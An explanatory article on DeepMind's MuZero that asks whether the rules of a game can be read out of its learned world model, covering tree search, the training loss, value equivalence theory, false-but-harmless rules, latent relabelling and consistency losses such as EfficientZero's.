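# Can the rules learned by MuZero-style agents be read from their world models?

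## How MuZero plans without being given the rules

MuZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learns to play board games and video games. It chooses moves by looking ahead, but nobody programs the game's rules into that lookahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the program. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, and it beat the best earlier average scores across 57 Atari video games. It plans with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, so whatever it uses in place of the rules of chess is encoded in millions of numerical weights. Whether people can read the rules from those weights is a separate question from how well MuZero plays,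 and is harder to answer.

The design is still in use. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), for instance, keeps MuZero's three-part model and training method but splits the model's internal state into slots that stand for objects.

### Acting, rewards and looking ahead

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, here a game, and improves by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard. The agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a reward, a number that scores what just happened. In Atari games the reward is the points gained at that step. In board games it is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

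A policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state. Schrittwieser (2020), in *MuZero Intuition*, compares it to a human player's first guess on glancing at the board. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on. In some games a discount factor makes later rewards count for less, but chess has no discounting and the value is the expected result.

A program with a good policy, or a good value estimate, can already play decently without planning. Monte Carlo tree search improves on both by trying out lines of play. It builds a tree whose root is the current position, whose branches are actions, and whose other nodes are the situations that those actions lead to. MuZero repeats the following steps 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari:

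1. Start at the root and go down the tree, taking the action with the highest score at each node, until the path leaves the part of the tree that already exists.
2. Add a new node there, and run the network on it to get move probabilities and a value.
3. Carry that value back up the path. Every action on the path keeps a visit count $N$ and a running average value $Q$, and both now change.

The score in step 1 is, near enough,

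$$Q(s,a) + 1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the policy prior, the move probabilities that the network gives to the search before any looking ahead. (The full formula adds a logarithmic term to the 1.25, which comes to about 0.04 after 800 visits.) The left-hand term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The right-hand term favours actions that have a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits mount up.

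When the simulations are over, the program picks its move according to the visit counts at the root. Those counts, turned into fractions, usually make a better policy than the prior that guided the search, so training pushes the prior towards them. The improved prior then guides better searches, and the cycle repeats.

### Four kinds of rule

A tree search needs a way to work out where each move leads. An ordinary game program uses the rules for this, and "the rules" covers several things. Noughts and crosses is small enough to show all of them.

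- Transition rules fix how an action changes the state. Marking a blank cell puts the player's mark there, leaves the other eight cells as they were, and passes the turn to the opponent.
- Legality rules fix which actions a player may take: only blank cells, and only on one's own turn.
- Ending rules fix when play stops: when somebody has three in a row, or when no blank cell remains.
- Scoring rules fix what the players get. A line wins, and a full board without a line is a draw.

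Computer scientists have a notation for this purpose, the Game Description Language, in which a game is a short logic program. Strass (2026), in *Game Description Language*, writes out noughts and crosses in it. The keywords `next`, `legal`, `terminal` and `goal` correspond to the four kinds above. The legality rule, for example, is

`legal(P, mark(X, Y)) :- true(cell(X, Y, b)) & true(control(P))`

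which means that player P may mark the cell at X, Y if that cell is blank (b) and P has the turn. Strass also draws attention to something that human players never think of as a rule. The program has to state that marked cells keep their marks and that untouched blank cells stay blank, because otherwise they would have no contents at all on the next turn. Of the four clauses that fix what the cells hold next, three concern cells that do not change. A learned model faces the same demand, since it too has to carry the rest of the board along while one cell changes.

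### Where AlphaZero uses the rules, and what MuZero has there

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator of each game. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search relies on the simulator to compute state transitions, determine which actions are available at each node, and detect the end of the game.

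For state transitions, MuZero replaces AlphaZero's simulator with a learned dynamics function. The simulator computes the exact position at every node of the search tree. Each node of MuZero's tree instead holds a latent state, the vector or stack of planes that the network uses in place of the position (the MuZero paper calls it the hidden state). The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and produces the next latent state.

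AlphaZero's chess network gives a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves. At every node of the search tree, the program looks up which moves are legal, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the rest. This is called masking. MuZero masks only at the root, where it can consult the real game. Deeper in the tree, all 4,672 moves remain available, and only the policy prior keeps the search away from illegal ones. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this works because the network rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games.

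A low prior on illegal moves is much weaker than a legality rule. The network computes its priors with an exponential function, so they never reach exactly zero, and a legal blunder can have a prior as tiny as an illegal move's. The output therefore doesn't distinguish moves that are forbidden from moves that are never worth playing. Masking at the root also keeps illegal moves out of every game that MuZero plays, so the dynamics function is never trained on what should follow one, and its output for an illegal move can be anything.

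MuZero's search occasionally considers illegal moves. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes a search tree for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, that includes stones placed on occupied points. A decoder, a network that turns latent states back into boards, produced only blurry images of these impossible positions.

*Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead presents a MuZero-like agent that predicts the legal actions directly, giving an explicit output that can be checked against the rules. Schrittwieser wrote in a reply to a reader of his blog that MuZero can also learn in a game that lets it attempt illegal moves. It would learn that these moves lead to a low value and avoid them.

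AlphaZero's search stops at a finished position and takes the true result from the simulator. MuZero's search treats finished positions like any others, so it can continue past checkmate, and it always uses the value the network predicts. Training treats the end of a game as an absorbing state, one that no action leaves, so that the predicted value should stay the same however many further moves the search adds. MuZero therefore has no separate component for the ending rule or the scoring rule, and if the network captures them at all, it does so through regularities in its predictions.

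### Three functions and one loss

The model has three parts, which share one set of weights $\theta$ for the purposes of notation:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the real observations up to time $t$ into a latent state $s^0$, which becomes the root of the search. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward $r$. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. In $s^k$, the superscript $k$ counts imagined steps from the root. Applying $g$ repeatedly to its own output, with no new observation, is called unrolling. A search runs $h$ once, on the real position, and every latent state below the root comes from unrolling.

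The latent state is large. In board games it has the same height and width as the board and 256 planes, which for chess makes 8 × 8 × 256, or 16,384 numbers. Twelve planes of ones and zeros are enough to record where all the pieces stand (six types for each side). There is ample room for the whole position, then, but room alone does not decide what training puts there. What decides it is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

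$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, l^r_k + l^v_k + l^p_k \,\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K = 5$, so each training example covers a real position and five imagined steps.

The reward term $l^r_k$ compares the predicted reward $r^k$ with the reward $u_{t+k}$ that the environment gave $k$ steps after time $t$. This term matters in Atari, but the paper omits it for board games because nothing is scored before the end.

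The value term $l^v_k$ compares the predicted value $v^k$ with a target $z$ for the same step. In board games, $z$ is the final result of the game, and the loss is the squared difference. Atari games can last half an hour, so there $z$ is the sum of the discounted rewards from the next ten steps and the value that the search estimated at the end of those steps.

The policy term $l^p_k$ is the cross-entropy between the predicted policy $\mathbf{p}^k$ and $\pi_{t+k}$, the visit fractions from the search the program ran at that point in the game. It is smallest when the two distributions agree.

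The last term, $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, keeps the weights small and has nothing to do with any particular game.

### One training example, step by step

Suppose a MuZero-style program is learning noughts and crosses and has just finished this game. X starts in the centre and O replies in the middle of the top row. X takes the top-left corner, and O blocks the diagonal at the bottom right. X takes the middle of the left column, which threatens two lines. O blocks the middle row, and X completes the left column with the seventh move. The program has stored every board and move, the visit fractions of every search, and the result. Training now draws the position that followed the second move.

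- At $k=0$, $h$ turns the board with its two marks into $s^0$. From $s^0$, $f$ computes probabilities for the nine cells and a value. The loss compares the probabilities with the visit fractions from X's search in this position, and the value with the result, a win for X.
- At $k=1$, $g$ receives $s^0$ and the move that X really made, the top-left corner, and returns $s^1$. From $s^1$, $f$ computes a new policy and value. The targets are the visit fractions from O's search in the next real position and, again, the result of the game.
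- At $k=2$, $3$ and $4$ the same thing happens with the next three moves. Each time $g$ works on its own previous output, so an error in $s^1$ carries over into everything after it.
- At $k=5$, $g$ receives $s^4$ and the winning move and returns $s^5$. The game is over and the program ran no search here, so there is no policy to imitate, and only the outcome remains as a target.

Gradient descent then adjusts $h$, $g$ and $f$ together, passing the error signal back through all five applications of $g$. The board-game experiments used a million of these training steps, each on a batch of 2,048 positions.

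The paper and its accompanying pseudocode, which the GitHub user ipsec reposted in *MuZero pseudocode*, handle that last step differently. In the paper's equations, every value target in a board game is the final result, so $v^5$ should indicate that X won. In the pseudocode, the value target for a finished position is zero, and the win appears as the reward that $g$ should predict for the winning move. Both versions give the search what it needs, but someone checking whether the network has learned that three in a row wins would have to look at $f$ in the first case and $g$ in the second. Read literally, the pseudocode also stops unrolling at the last real move, so the network gets no training on what comes after the game ends. This would fit the Gomoku results in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, where boards decoded from beyond the end of the game are also blurry.

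The real boards after moves three to seven are stored, but the calculation in the example doesn't use them. The program doesn't run $h$ on each board and compare the results with $s^1$ to $s^5$, nor does it require that a decoder be able to redraw the boards from the latent states. No term in the loss requires a latent state to resemble a board, to contain enough information to reconstruct one, or to change as a board changes.

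Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a strength, because the model need not use capacity on details that make no difference to planning. They write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". In *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the journal version, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) illustrate the point with an umbrella, since knowing that it will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops. Such training aims for value equivalence, which is defined without reference to boards and requires only that the model give the same value calculations as the real environment for a stated set of policies and value functions.

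### What the programmers still supply

The common description of MuZero as playing "without the rules" applies only to its search below the root. The program as a whole still receives a good deal of information about the game. Anyone who inspects the network needs to know what that information was to avoid concluding that MuZero learned it in training.

MuZero is given a fixed list of actions for each game, with 362 in Go, 4,672 in chess, 11,259 in shogi and 18 in Atari. The chess list comes from AlphaZero, where Silver and colleagues built it from knowledge of how pieces move. For each of the 64 squares, it has 56 moves along straight lines and diagonals, eight knight's moves and nine kinds of underpromotion (turning a pawn into a knight, bishop or rook). The network cannot choose a move of any other shape, so it never has to learn that such moves are illegal.

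The dynamics function also receives each action as a map of the board. In Go, this is a board-sized plane of 0s with a single 1 where the stone goes. In chess, separate planes mark the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to. The network therefore does not have to learn which part of the board each action concerns, as it would if actions were only numbered.

MuZero still receives the legal moves at the root from the real game. It also receives the end of play, the winner and, in Atari, the points at each step, as listed in lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College. The pseudocode also hard-codes a transition rule, the alternation of turns. At each node of the tree, the search code tracks whose turn it is and flips the sign of the value accordingly.

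The representation function receives the last eight positions in Go and shogi, and the last 32 frames and actions in Atari. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the number to 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly. A chess game can be drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, or because of repeated positions, and a single position doesn't show how close either draw is. A hundred positions cover fifty moves by each side. Below the root, the model receives no history, so the search can predict a draw several moves ahead only if the latent state keeps track of how close the draw is. A decoder could reconstruct the board perfectly from a latent state that lacks this information.

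### Three grades of recovery

"Recovering the rules" from such a network can mean several things, and published attempts differ greatly in how much they achieve. These attempts can be sorted into three grades.

State recovery means that the true situation can be read from the latent state. In noughts and crosses, this would mean using $s^0$ to correctly report the contents of all nine cells and whose turn it is. Researchers can attempt this with a decoder or with a probe, which is a small predictor they train on a frozen network's activations to test whether a named quantity can be read from them. State recovery is possible even if the network has learned no rules, since it would succeed with a representation function that merely copied its input.

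Transition recovery also requires each action to change the latent state as the real rules dictate. If the action is "mark the top-left corner", the next latent state should represent the same board with only that mark added and the other player to move. This must hold even for actions the agent rarely takes, which is difficult because the training games come from the agent's own behaviour policy, the way of acting that produced the data, and a strong player leaves most legal moves unplayed. A model could be right about every move a good player would consider but wrong about most of the others, and the agent's results in play might never reveal the errors.

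A rule statement is a compact written condition, equation or program that reproduces the transitions, such as Strass's clauses for noughts and crosses. Transition recovery does not provide one. A researcher could check a dynamics function on a million positions, find no error, and still have no description of the rules shorter than the weights and the list of checks. A rule statement can also be accurate about the network but false about the game. If the network had learned that a stone may be placed on an occupied point and replace the stone there, an accurate rule statement would include that false rule.

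## Why the training objective does not fix the rules

Training makes MuZero's model predict rewards, values and search policies. Many different models can predict all three equally well, and some of them contain false rules. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) identifies which models are interchangeable for an agent that plans with values. We therefore can't assume that a network trained this way contains the true rules.

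### The value equivalence principle

The theory rests on the Bellman operator, a standard tool for computing values. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number. The operator turns $v$ into a new function:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $r(s,A)$ is its reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new number for a state is the average one-step reward plus the discounted old number for the next state. Repeating this calculation from any starting $v$ brings the numbers closer to $v_\pi$, the true values of the states under $\pi$.

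A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own Bellman operators, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Grimm and colleagues call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

An agent that uses only the policies in $\Pi$ and the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ would compute the same thing with the model as with the real environment. The models for which this is true form a class, $\mathcal{M}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$, which always includes a perfect model. Each added policy or function is another requirement, so it can shrink the class but never enlarge it.

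With enough tests, only the true model is left. The number needed is finite when the environment is, because a model that has the right rewards and passes for two functions also passes for every weighted sum of them. It is enough to have as many functions as there are states, none of them a weighted sum of the others, and one policy per action that always takes that action. (If the true model is too complex for the network to represent, the class is then empty.)

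Testing a model on fewer policies and functions can leave much about the transition probabilities undetermined. Grimm and colleagues show that with $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the transition probabilities keep at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$ degrees of freedom, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. They also note that if there are fewer independent policies than actions, no collection of functions is enough to determine what every action does. This matters for MuZero because its training games leave most legal moves untried.

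### A false rule that leaves the values right

A small example shows how training can leave a wrong rule in a model. An agent in a corridor of three cells can stay or advance at each step. Reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A lamp on the wall switches between red and blue at every step. The agent's model is correct except that its lamp never changes colour.

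From cell 1, "always advance" reaches cell 3 on the second step, so it is worth 0.9 in both the corridor and the model. The value of "advance only on red" differs between the two. If the lamp starts on red, the agent in the corridor moves to cell 2, waits out one blue step, and then moves to cell 3, which is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In the model, the lamp stays red, so the agent never has to wait. If the lamp starts on blue, the agent in the model waits forever.

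| Policy, starting from cell 1 | True value | Value in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Always advance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Advance only on red, lamp starts red | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Advance only on red, lamp starts blue | 0.729 | 0 |

The false rule therefore goes unnoticed unless someone evaluates a policy that depends on the lamp. Every policy that ignores the lamp has the same value in the model as in reality, and planning with the model gives the best policy, "always advance".

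There are six combinations of cell and lamp color, with two actions in each. Functions that depend only on the cell are enough to determine which cell each action leads to. They don't constrain the twelve probabilities of the lamp being red after each action in each combination. One more function, equal to 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is blue, would determine all twelve, but no policy that ignores the lamp has such a value function.

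Suppose MuZero had learned to play this game well. Its rewards, values and visit fractions would be the same for red and blue, so the loss would not penalise the false rule. An untrained network might happen to treat the two colours differently, and the lamp would then affect training for a while, but this effect would fade as play improved. The representation function might drop the lamp, or it might copy the colour into $s^0$ and leave the dynamics function to get the next colour wrong. In the second case, a probe on $s^0$ would read the lamp perfectly, so state recovery would succeed even though transition recovery failed.

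### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition allows any function as a test, including many that are not the value of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, kept only the tests that use real value functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each of them has the same value in the model as in the environment:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

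If a model has the right values for all deterministic policies (those that always pick the same action in the same state), then planning for the best policy in the model also gives the best policy in the environment. To see why, suppose some other deterministic policy were better in the environment than the model's best policy. Both have their true values in the model, so the other policy would be better there too, which is a contradiction. This guarantee can fail if the model isn't required to have the right value for every deterministic policy, since the one left out could be the only optimal policy and the model could undervalue it.

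The guarantee does not extend to the rules, because the class usually contains several models even when the set includes every policy. Grimm and colleagues showed this in Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 squares where the agent can try to move in any of the four compass directions. Each action moves it in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They trained models to have the right values for all policies, picked one of the models at random, and plotted where the environment's optimal policy led the agent in that model. The agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid forbids, but the errors balanced out, so the values were still right. The models were tables of probabilities over the real squares, so anyone could read their incorrect transition rules directly, without decoding a latent state.

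A model that has to match the values of only one policy can differ far more from the real environment. In the corridor, the policy "always advance" is worth 0.9 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2. Suppose that in the model the agent never moves, but receives a reward at every step forever, 0.09 in cell 1 and 0.1 in cell 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards add up to exactly 0.9 and 1. The 2021 paper uses the same construction in its proofs.

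This case is relevant because the link to MuZero covers only one policy. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified MuZero loss, with squared errors for values and rewards and no policy term. Under a smoothness assumption about the value errors, they proved that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell^{\mu}\right] \;\geq\; \lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \rVert^2$$

where $\ell^\mu$ is the simplified loss, $C$ is a constant, $\pi$ is the behaviour policy and $K$ is the number of unrolled steps. The right-hand side is zero only if the model is proper value equivalent for $\pi$ (at least in the states that $\pi$ visits). Driving the loss to zero therefore ensures the right values for the policy that produced the data. The planning guarantee needs them for all deterministic policies.

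The real loss is somewhat stricter than this bound suggests. It compares predicted and real rewards at each step, so it would penalize the motionless corridor, where the model predicts 0.09 and the real reward is 0. The loss for board games has no reward term and so lacks this check. The policy term adds further constraints. In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues count MuZero's policy outputs among the functions it has to get right, and suggest that its mixture of policies and functions may be enough to plan in complex environments. Later experiments have measured how well this conjecture holds for trained agents.

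In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues also tested whether training the model on more policies helps. They stored 128 past versions of the agent's policy and value function and added a loss that trained the model to predict those values too. Across 57 Atari games, the extra loss slightly improved final scores (p = 0.044). They compared scores and not transitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules in the model became more accurate.

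*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of model as a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it is right about values even where it is wrong about observations. That trade-off may suit an economist or a game-playing program, but it is a poor one for someone who wants to learn the rules from the model.

### When the wrong model has the lower loss

In environments with chance events, a false model can have a lower loss than the true one, not just an equal loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that for a family of losses that includes MuZero's, the model with the lowest loss is not always a correct one when models are stochastic, meaning they draw the next state at random. *λ-models* (2023) had already warned that MuZero's loss, designed for deterministic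 models, does not extend to stochastic ones in a simple way.

A biased coin is enough to show the problem. Say that 60% of the time it leads to a state worth 1, and otherwise to a state worth 0. A stochastic model has to learn the probability $q$ of the good state. The loss draws one next state from the model, takes one real next state from the data, and squares the difference between their values. The two draws are independent, so the average loss is the probability that they differ:

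$$0.4\,q + 0.6\,(1-q)$$

The true model, with $q = 0.6$, has a loss of 0.48. A model in which the coin always lands well has a loss of 0.4, so training would favour it even though it gets both the rule and the average value wrong. Voelcker and colleagues show that, in general, the loss contains an unwanted term, the variance of the model's predicted values, which favours models with too little randomness.

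They found a second fault that remains even if the true model replaces the learned one. The loss compares the value of a state drawn from the model with what followed a different state in the real data. In the coin example, this would push the predicted values of the good and bad states both towards 0.6.

The proposed remedy for the first fault is to draw several next states from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it. For the second, the recommended remedy is to train the value function separately with a standard method. In small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were almost deterministic. It also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoid tasks, but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

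The original MuZero avoids both faults because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that a deterministic model can predict the right average value one step ahead in a random environment. Their proof assumes that the states form a continuous range, so that some state is always worth exactly the average. For the coin, a deterministic model would predict the right value by moving to a state worth 0.6, which the coin never leads to, so someone inspecting the model would find no sign of a coin.

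### Relabelling the latent state

Even a model with perfectly correct rules can store them in an arbitrary code. Let $\varphi$ be any invertible map from latent states to latent states, and write $g^s$ and $g^r$ for the two outputs of the dynamics function, the next latent state and the reward. Now build a second network:

$$h' = \varphi \circ h \qquad g'^{\,s}(s,a) = \varphi\big(g^s(\varphi^{-1}(s),a)\big) \qquad g'^{\,r}(s,a) = g^r(\varphi^{-1}(s),a) \qquad f' = f \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

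The second network starts from $\varphi(s^0)$. At each step it applies $\varphi^{-1}$, then the old dynamics, then $\varphi$, so its latent state after $k$ steps is $\varphi(s^k)$. Its prediction function applies $\varphi^{-1}$ first and then the old prediction function. Both networks therefore produce the same rewards, policies, values and searches. No amount of game data can show which network is right, so the coordinates of a latent state mean nothing by themselves.

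In the corridor, for example, suppose a network tracks the cell and the lamp correctly but stores the lamp as a bit that is 1 for red and 0 for blue in cells 1 and 3, and the reverse in cell 2. A researcher who checks the bit only in cell 1 will conclude that 1 always means red. When the agent stays put, the lamp switches at every step and so does the bit. When the agent advances, the lamp switches but the code flips too, so the bit doesn't change. The researcher would report that the network's rule stops the lamp from switching when the agent advances, although the rule is correct.

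Relabelling does less harm than the false lamp rule, because an invertible map loses no information. A decoder trained on the second network can learn to undo $\varphi$, so state recovery and transition recovery both remain possible. But a given plane may have different meanings in two training runs, and a simple probe may miss a quantity that the network encodes in a complicated way.

Real networks cannot use every possible encoding of the latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale each latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, which rules out maps that break this range. Latent planes and actions are both laid out like the board, and each convolution combines only neighbouring squares (a 3 × 3 patch). This makes it easiest for the network to keep information about a square near that square, although sixteen blocks of convolutions can carry it across a whole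 chessboard. The weight penalty in the loss also favours some codes, but only because they need smaller weights. None of this fixes the order of the 256 planes, because shuffling them along with the matching weights changes neither the predictions nor the size of the weights.

In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered relabelling in linear systems with Gaussian noise, a setting simple enough for proofs. The agent tries to keep a cost low and learns its latent state by predicting future costs. With suitably scaled coordinates, the predicted cost depends only on the length of the latent vector. Rotating or reflecting the latent space leaves lengths unchanged, so cost prediction cannot determine the space's orientation.

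This causes a practical problem that Tian and colleagues call coordinate misalignment. Their MuZero-style method estimates the current and next latent states in two separate regressions, which can give them different orientations. The dynamics function would then take its input in one coordinate system and give its output in another, so it could not be unrolled. Tian and colleagues use a matrix to align the two systems. They note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, where each output has to serve as the next input. Many later agents also add a loss that directly compares predicted latent states with encoded ones.

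With the alignment in place, the method provably learns a near-optimal controller and recovers the best available estimate of the system's true state, up to a change of coordinates. So predicting costs alone can sometimes recover the whole state. But the proof requires that every part of the state eventually affect the cost, and that the training data come from random inputs that disturb every part of the system.

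### How much of the board Go forces the network to keep

Go comes close to meeting the first condition, because almost any stone can affect the result in some continuation. For example, a stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a chain of forcing moves works or whether a group of stones survives. If the latent state left stones out, the network would sooner or later mispredict the winner or the next move. Learning to predict value and policy may therefore require the latent state to encode most of the board.

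MuZero's results in Go give this argument some support. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then let it search for up to 10 seconds per move. It still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. An agent whose model regularly misplaced important stones would probably have done worse in searches that long. The Atari results are much weaker evidence, because extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it just follows its policy prior. An agent can get a high Atari score this way even if its dynamics function is poor.

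The argument makes it plausible that the state can be recovered in Go for stones that still matter, but it doesn't cover the whole board in every position. The value target records who won, not by how much, so once one side is far ahead, a stone in a settled corner may not affect the winner or the best move. The loss then doesn't penalize the network for failing to represent that stone.

Value targets also do little to constrain how the model changes the board from move to move. In the noughts-and-crosses example, the value target was a win for X at every imagined step, so a model that never changed the board would fit those targets perfectly. The policy targets rule out such a model because the best cell differs from one position to the next, but they only distinguish positions in which the search prefers different moves.

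The case for transition recovery is even weaker. MuZero learns from its own games, not from random inputs, so it does not meet the second condition. Every stone on the board matters, but that is no evidence that the network can predict the effect of a move that never appears in those games.

The dynamics function may also contain more than the rules. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero although it used a smaller network at each node of the search, with 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of the dynamics function may deepen the network's analysis of the position. If they are right, the function mixes the rules of Go with analysis of the position. The latent state after several imagined moves could then differ from a fresh encoding of the same board even if both represent the stones correctly.

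## Comparing predicted latent states with encoded ones

Take a game that an agent has already played, with every observation and action on file. A researcher can produce a latent state for each moment of it in two ways. One is to run the representation function on the real observations at every step. The other is to run it once, at the start, and then unroll the dynamics function along the recorded actions. In symbols, with $g$ standing only for the latent-state output of the dynamics function,

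$$z_t = h(o_0,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad \hat z_0 = z_0, \quad \hat z_{t+1} = g(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

The $z_t$ form the encoded path and the $\hat z_t$ form the unrolled path. If the dynamics function tracks the game correctly and encodes states the same way as the representation function, the two paths coincide. Checking this doesn't require knowing what any coordinate means, so the arbitrary labelling of latent states is no obstacle. However, MuZero's loss has no term that compares the two paths.

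### Where the paths part in MuZero

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agents were tiny by MuZero's standards, with latent states of 4 or 8 numbers. To draw these states in three dimensions, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

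The true state of Mountain Car is the car's position and velocity. De Vries and colleagues ran the trained representation function on a grid of positions and velocities and plotted the results. The grid reappeared as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. This is state recovery, but it is easy here because the network received the position and velocity as input.

Low-value states also lay at one end of the sheet and high-value states at the other, even where they were neighbours on the original grid. De Vries and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MuZero had grouped states that are a few moves apart, and so had learned essential parts of the dynamics. They also note that in Mountain Car, which has one starting region and one goal, states a few moves apart have similar values. The sheet would therefore look much the same if the network had grouped states by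 value alone.

Some of the structure comes from MuZero's rescaling of each latent state to the range from 0 to 1. In a latent state of four numbers, this fixes one at 0 and one at 1, leaving two free. The plots showed an excess of 0s and 1s in all four dimensions. This rescaling would hardly matter in chess, where the latent state has thousands of numbers.

De Vries and colleagues then plotted the two paths for a successful run. The paths started from the same point but separated, and the unrolled path went through a completely different region of the latent space. The same thing happened in repeated experiments.

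A mismatch between predicted and encoded states doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong rules. In noughts and crosses, for example, the representation function could record the two players' marks as 1 and 2, while the dynamics function writes them as 3 and 4. As long as the dynamics and prediction functions can read both codes, every prediction can be right even if the states never match. Having two codes is wasteful because the network has to learn the same things separately for each. Researchers may also find that a decoder they trained on encoded states fails on predicted ones.

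A further experiment suggests that the unrolled states did contain useful information. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the agents in Mountain Car, letting them see the real state only at fixed intervals. All the agents, including plain MuZero, still solved the task with 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One variant solved it with 200 steps between observations, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from a single run. Mountain Car is also an easy test because the solution is always much the same swing, so an agent might succeed by tracking only how far through the swing it is.

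### Training the paths to agree

De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to MuZero's loss. The first, which they call contrastive regularisation, penalises the distance between the paths:

$$l^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert z_{t+k} - \hat z_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

They blocked this loss from changing the encoded states $z_{t+k}$, so it only moves the unrolled path towards the encoded one. The second addition trains a decoder along with the agent and penalises the difference between the real observation and the decoder's reconstruction from each unrolled latent state.

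Both losses brought the paths closer together in Mountain Car, and the contrastive loss made them nearly coincide. The variant that coped with 200 blind steps also used the contrastive loss. Both losses sped up learning in Mountain Car but didn't change the final performance. In Cart Pole, plain MuZero solved the task about 75% of the time, and neither loss consistently helped. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the losses help most when rewards are rare. Cart Pole gives a reward at every step, which may be enough to organise the latent space.

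A representation function can minimize the distance between predicted and encoded latent states by giving every observation the same latent state, which makes prediction perfect but the latent state useless (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026, *LeWorldModel*). This is called collapse, and a common precaution is to block the gradient through one of the two states. MuZero's own losses also discourage collapse, because values that vary can't be predicted from a constant latent state.

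EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, made this kind of consistency loss common. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues argue that with so little data, rewards, values and policies don't provide enough information to train a dynamics function. The encoded next state supplies hundreds of target numbers at each step. EfficientZero unrolls its model for five steps and compares the predicted states with the encoded ones after passing both through a small extra network.

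Scores in these experiments are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. EfficientZero averaged 1.943 over 26 games with the consistency loss and 0.881 without it. None of the other changes to MuZero that Ye and colleagues tested made as much difference. They also found that a decoder could rebuild upcoming screens from unrolled latent states only if the network had been trained with this loss.

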